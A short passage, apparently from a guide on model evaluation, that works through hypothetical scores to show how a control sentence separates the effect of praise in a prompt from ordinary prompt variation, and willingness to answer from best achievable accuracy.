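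Suppose that on the 900 reporting questions, when the model has to answer, it gets 70% right with the neutral prompt and 74% with either praise or the control sentence. The estimate of what it can do rises to 74%, less the sampling error, but the gain can't be attributed to praise because the control sentence raised the score just as much. If instead all three prompts give 70% when the model has to answer, and praise leads only when the model may decline, then praise has made the model more willing to answer without raising the model's best score. If no frame beats the neutral prompt, whether or not the model may decline, the tester can keep the neutral prompt and put the remaining effort into budgets, tools and training.
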